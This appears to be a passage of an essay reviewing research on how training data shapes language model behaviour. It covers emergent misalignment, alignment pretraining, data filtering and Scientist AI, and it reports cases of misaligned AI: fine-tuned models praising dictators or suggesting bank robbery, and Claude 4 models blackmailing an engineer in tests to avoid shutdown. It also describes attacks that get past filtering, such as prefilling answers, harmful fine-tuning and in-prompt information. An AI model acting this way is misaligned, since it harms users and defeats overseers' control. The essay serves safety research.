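Post-training can also change what a model does in contexts that the new training did not cover. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the experiment that made this widely known, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious answers, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. This behavior, which they called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

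Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o. Training on incorrect advice in any of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time.

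Perfect prediction of the new training data would not have prevented this. That data contained only code, or only car advice, so the loss on it does not directly measure how the model answers questions about dictators or bank robberies.

The leading explanation is that the model infers a character. An assistant that puts insecure code in an answer without telling the user is probably malicious, careless or sarcastic, and a malicious assistant behaves badly on other topics too. If the user has asked for insecure code, writing it is evidence only of obedience, which explains why changing the request changes the result. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of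 the trained reasoning models.

Nadaf compares this with a second explanation, that training on the narrow task happens to change parts of the network that also control other behaviour. In a model with no bad training, he first found internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking those directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This favours the idea that bad training uses a character the model already has. But all the results come from one model, and the blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.

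Other results fit the character explanation less well. In Nadaf's own training runs on code, the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure one, 4.5% to 8.0% compared with 1.8% to 5.2%. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. Almost any unusual training may produce rates of a few percent, but that cannot easily explain rates around 30%, or why training on correct advice did no harm in GPT-4o.

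According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), harmful training also makes a model worse at playing distinct characters. If so, it damages the model's ability to simulate people, in addition to selecting a worse character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features associated with emergent misalignment to web pages about villains and domination. Training on questions and answers made from those pages reliably made a model misaligned, but training on the pages themselves did not, so a model can evidently learn from text about villains without its assistant acting like one.

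The effect is easy to reverse once somebody notices it. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Preventing it while still teaching the narrow behaviour is harder. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested several methods, including a KL penalty and added safe data, and none fully confined the misbehaviour to the topic of the training data.

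### Who chooses the prompts?

porby accepts that a capable predictor becomes dangerous in the wrong conditions, but thinks people can avoid those conditions and have good reason to. Telling a powerful system to pursue a badly specified goal as hard as possible usually produces something useless before it produces something deadly. A company that wants a working product will notice and choose a gentler use. Nobody has to write down everything they value either, because a strong predictor can infer most of what a request leaves unsaid.

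A commenter replied with the case of a trading firm that tells an AI to maximise profits. If the AI trades on inside information and hides it well, the firm makes money and other people bear the harm. The firm might also misjudge its control over the system and learn this only after an irreversible mistake. porby answered, without calling it a guarantee, that such behaviour isn't easy to reach by accident, and that smaller failures should come first and be visible enough for liability rules to make companies careful.

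Even on this view, the remaining risk from misuse is large. In the same discussion, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75 to 80% of that to misuse, which implies about a 23% chance of a catastrophe from misuse. porby also agreed with a commenter that a very capable predictor could not be consistently safe if anyone could download and modify it, whereas a company that keeps the model on its own computers can at least filter requests.

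Hubinger and colleagues are less confident that people will be careful, because trying a new prompt is so easy. A company that wants to catch up has good reason to copy the leader's training method, since training is expensive and a proven method is less likely to fail, but it has no such reason to copy the leader's prompts. The careful prompts that they recommend also protect only the people who use them. Even a well-meaning member of the leading team might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they plan to retire, and receive text written by a hostile AI.

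The incentives porby describes affect what most users do, but one user who behaves differently may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to filter prompts, plan in detail how they will use their own models, and protect those models from theft. They also want the first careful users to do something with the model that makes everyone safer before less careful groups have an equally good model.

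## What the predicted text contains

Developers can filter prompts to limit what people can ask a model to predict, and they can also change the text it learns from. Excess loss can't show whether that text is safe, because it depends only on probabilities, not on what the words mean.

Two hypothetical councils each have an archive of what their treasurers did whenever they found a surplus. In both archives, treasurers report the surplus nine times in ten. The rest of the time, treasurers in the first archive put it in the reserve fund, while those in the second steal it. Each council trains a model on its own archive and lets software carry out whatever the model predicts. Both models' predictions are slightly wrong in the same way.

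| | First council | Second council |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the archive | 90% report, 10% reserve | 90% report, 10% steal |
| Model's probabilities | 80% report, 20% reserve | 80% report, 20% steal |
| Loss | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Excess loss | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Thefts per 100 surpluses | 0 | 20 |

Someone who saw only the losses couldn't tell these models apart. With more training, both models could reach zero excess loss, and the second would then steal 10 of every 100 surpluses, as the treasurers in its archive did.

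### What web pages hold

Companies take much of their pretraining text from the web. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up collections made from it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sampled a million pages from each and had GPT-4o sort them. They classed a page as toxic if it promoted a harm or explained how to cause it, and as topical if it discussed the harm neutrally, as a news report or a page on suicide prevention does.

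| Collection | Toxic pages | Of these, illegal activity | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual, mostly pornography. The pages on illegal activity, which include guides to financial fraud and hacking, matter more for a model that might run a council's accounts. In a billion pages, 0.8% is eight million. C4 and FineWeb had already gone through keyword filters, but these can miss a fraud guide that contains no offensive words.

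These percentages are rough. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, 87% of the pages GPT-4o called toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic ones. But about a third of those test pages were toxic, while few pages on the web are, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of what it flagged there.

Other text is dangerous even though it was written without harmful intent. A paper on how a flu virus came to spread through the air between mammals can help people prepare for a pandemic, but it can also help someone who wants to start one.

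The web also contains much writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched a large web collection for general discussion of AI and for hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the collection. The share about hostile AI must be smaller, since the filter also caught ordinary mentions of AI.

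### How much of the web AIs have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They scored every page with one AI detector and scored the pages containing English with a second. They used the snapshots from before 2022, when hardly anybody published AI text, to estimate how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI writing. They also ran the detectors on documents of known origin to estimate how often they missed AI writing. They then used a statistical model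 to correct for both errors and weight the sample to match the whole crawl.

The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 11.6% among the few hundred sites that the rest of the web links to most, and 27.5% among the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. It was about 6% for government and university sites.

A model's training data may contain more or less AI text than this. Visokay and colleagues counted pages, so a long article with one AI-edited paragraph counts the same as a page written entirely by AI. Companies also choose which pages to keep. The estimate leaves out the logs of commands and results that AI agents produce as they work, some of which companies deliberately add to training data. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on transcripts of AIs using tools.

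Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitators assumes that humans wrote the text, which is no longer true of a large part of the web. More AI text also makes an AI author more likely for any given prompt. In the earlier example of the council's rescue plan, AIs wrote 1% of all plans, and an unusually good plan had a 17% chance of coming from one. If AIs wrote 24% of plans, that chance would be 86%. Most of those AIs would be ordinary chatbots, and how harmless their plans were would depend on their training.

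### What base models write

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of how language models continue web text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which repeated the test on GPT-2, reports that it contains 99,442 sentence fragments from web pages. The model continues each fragment, and an automatic classifier scores the continuation for abusive language. Many of the fragments are harmless, so the test can show whether a model produces abusive language without provocation (*Projecting Out the Malice*, 2026).

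Mendu and colleagues wanted to cover more kinds of harm, including misinformation and crime. They took 10,376 passages from web pages, cut each one where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six base models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights write the next 200 tokens. About 27% of the continuations were toxic, ranging from about 10% after safe openings to 76% after toxic ones.

The 76% probably overstates how much toxicity the models added. For those passages, the classifier judged the opening and the continuation together, so it could label a passage toxic because of its opening even if the model continued it harmlessly. The models also always chose the likeliest next token, which doesn't reproduce how often each continuation occurs in the data. A test of faithful prediction would sample continuations and compare them with how the original pages went on. Still, the rates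 differed little between the six models. If better prediction made continuations safer, the largest model should have had a noticeably lower rate than the smallest, since it presumably predicts text much better.

Newer tests have had similar results. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to answer offensive prompts with offensive replies, some of which a classifier rated more than 98% likely to be toxic. The post-trained versions did this much less often. In *SEDATE* (2026), suppressing certain neurons cut the share of unsafe output from base models by more than 50 percentage points in several cases, so more than half of the output in those cases must have been unsafe before the suppression.

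Post-training doesn't always make models much less likely to comply with harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports how often models complied with 20 harmful requests. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B complied 75% of the time and the post-trained version 57%. A post-trained Mistral model complied 95% of the time, and one of Google's Gemma models 5%. Twenty requests are too few for precise comparisons, but the large gap between the Mistral and Gemma models probably reflects how each company did its post-training.

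### Changing what a model reads about AI

When a prompt introduces an AI assistant, a base model predicts the assistant's behaviour based on the text about AIs in its training data. Tice and colleagues tested how much this text matters by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each.

The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, other documents replaced those that a filter had flagged. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The invented documents included news articles, research papers and plot summaries about AIs in high-stakes situations. In the third model's documents the AI did the wrong thing, and in the fourth's it did the right thing, often after considering the alternative.

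They then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them a misaligned action that would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its own goals. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the invented documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no documents had been written to match them.

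| What the base model read | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to what a model with no expectations about AIs would score. The third row is therefore weak evidence that stories about misaligned AIs produce misaligned AIs, especially since the added documents had no effect on the textbook questions. The evidence in the fourth row is much stronger, because changing about one token in a hundred cut misaligned answers by more than three quarters, including on questions that the documents didn't cover.

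All four models then had the same post-training on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AIs gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

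Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so developers may not have to retrain a model from scratch to use this method. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The models were small, and choosing between two given options is much easier than behaving well through a month of work with a council's accounts. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks, which leading companies now use heavily. The good documents also did not protect the models against the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause.

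### The norms in the same text

The web also contains much of what people have written about how to behave. In C4, Mendu and colleagues found about three pages that discussed a harm neutrally for every page that promoted one. To predict the text that follows a report of a treasurer's theft in a council's archive, a model has to learn that auditors object to missing money, that the local paper will print outraged articles and that a court may send the treasurer to prison. A model that predicted applause would have a higher loss. Training for lower loss therefore teaches a model human norms in detail, including many that nobody has written down as rules.

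Learning human norms from text gives a predictor an advantage over an agent trained only by reward, which learns about those norms only where breaking them lowers its reward. But a predictor also uses its knowledge of norms to write a thief's excuses. Whether it follows the norms depends on which character it is predicting, so the favourable argument is incomplete without evidence that a decent character is easy to bring out.

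In tests with invented scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. On this account, when the model was used as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs learned in pretraining, probably largely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

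To change those expectations, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

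Explanations also worked better than examples alone. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation like the ones in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the assistant's reasoning about its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%. The explanations may have worked by connecting the behaviour to norms the model had already learned.

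These results support the view that pretraining leaves a model with good characters as well as bad ones, and that fairly little text can shift the balance between them. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that such documents wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

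Good norms in the data don't make dangerous facts harmless, because a user may persuade a well-behaved assistant to reveal them or train its good behaviour away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning such facts in the first place. They chose biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and tested the models' knowledge of it with a public set of multiple-choice questions.

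Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". These were 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The stricter version removed all of them. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only those classified as relevant. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining documents.

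The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge didn't suffer. When the team then trained them on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, they still learned it far less readily than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Earlier suppression methods typically failed within a few hundred steps.

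A determined attacker could train for longer, although suitable text might be hard to get. The 24,453 documents used in the study came from a project that cost more than $200,000. An easier way around the filter is to put the information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could therefore find what the filter removed, though its user could too. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the topic, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both extra training and a prompt containing the answer.

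Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They guess that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on any particular fact. They also guess that a model may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. This would fit Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

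A filtered model is safer partly because it predicts the original web less accurately, with a higher loss on the biology papers that its developers removed. Filtering therefore improves safety by sacrificing some of the near-perfect prediction that the safety claim depends on.

### When a model works out what the filter removed

A filter can remove a statement but leave others from which a model can infer it. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, some of them harmful. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as unsafe, because it answers someone asking how to cause heart failure.

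Small models, with 135 million weights, were trained on text from this world and then taught to refuse harmful requests. One model never read an unsafe sentence, but it read about harmful effects in the safe direction and harmless effects in both directions, so it could learn to reverse any statement. When an attacker wrote the first word of its answer, the model gave the harmful information 31% of the time, and 43% of the time after further training on harmless data.

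Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero. But it also removed much useful knowledge, so the model's accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. Real developers face the same choice, and it should get harder as models improve, because models lower their loss partly by learning to infer facts from other facts.

Li and colleagues' method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, instead keeps the data and adds safety labels. A small classifier reads each passage of about 100 words and inserts a short label marking it as safe or unsafe. An unsafe passage also gets a marker that ends the text. The model learns to predict the labels along with the text, so when it writes, it regularly labels its own last passage and stops if the label is "unsafe". In the artificial world, this cut the two kinds of successful attack to 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on harmless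 questions.

They also tried the method on real web text, with a model of 1.7 billion weights. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model trained on the labels only in post-training. When attackers trained the model on harmful answers, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while two models trained without the method complied with more than 75%.

The 7% figure depends on the company keeping control of the model, because the company has to mix a few of its own safety examples into any further training and start each answer with the token that begins a label. Without those two measures, attackers succeeded 79.5% of the time, so the method offers little protection once anyone can download the model. Even with the company in control, a model that predicts the labels perfectly will reproduce the mistakes of the classifier that wrote them.

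*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a variant in which, during the last stage of training, the model reads harmful documents followed by written reflections on them, but the loss covers only the reflections. This stage therefore doesn't train the model to predict the harmful documents, although the model still needs to understand them to predict what a critical reader would write about them.

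### Text as evidence of what someone said

Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, would apply a similar separation to ordinary text. Before training, software would rewrite each document as a report that someone said it. For example, "Hello!" would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". The model could then learn from what people say without an incentive to say it too.

The change also gives the model something to predict that is definitely true or false. People disagree over whether red is the best colour, and perhaps no fact settles it, but it is true or false that a particular person said so. When someone asserts a claim, the model has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations, which might also include that the speaker was mistaken or lying. It would treat a published scientific theory as a hypothesis and compare it with rival theories by how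 well each fits direct observations.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 60% of councils have accounts that balance, and their treasurers always say so. In the other 40%, three treasurers in four also claim that the accounts balance. A perfect predictor of treasurers' reports will write "the accounts balance" 90% of the time. Ask Scientist AI whether the accounts really balance, given such a report, and the right answer is

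0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.67

It could learn how often treasurers mislead people from later audits and court cases.

Scientist AI addresses the danger that a model will continue a demanding prompt by writing as a hostile author. It would answer a question about the world with a probability and treat the hostile author's words as evidence to explain. It would also be less likely to acquire human drives such as self-preservation, because it would learn that people express them without learning to express them itself.

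The proposal depends on the model's ability to judge testimony. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the worry that, outside mathematics and formal science, most training data consists of people's claims, so the model would have few facts to check them against. The growth of AI text makes testimony harder to judge. If an AI makes a mistake and a hundred websites copy it, the model has to recognise that all hundred share a single source. On moral questions, the proposal does not guarantee that the model will find the truth, if there is one.

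Honest answers can also be dangerous. A correct explanation of how to hide a payment from auditors is equally useful to a thief whether the model presents it as fact or writes it in the voice of a crooked treasurer. Scientist AI would still need filtered data, or a separate check on its answers, to keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it.
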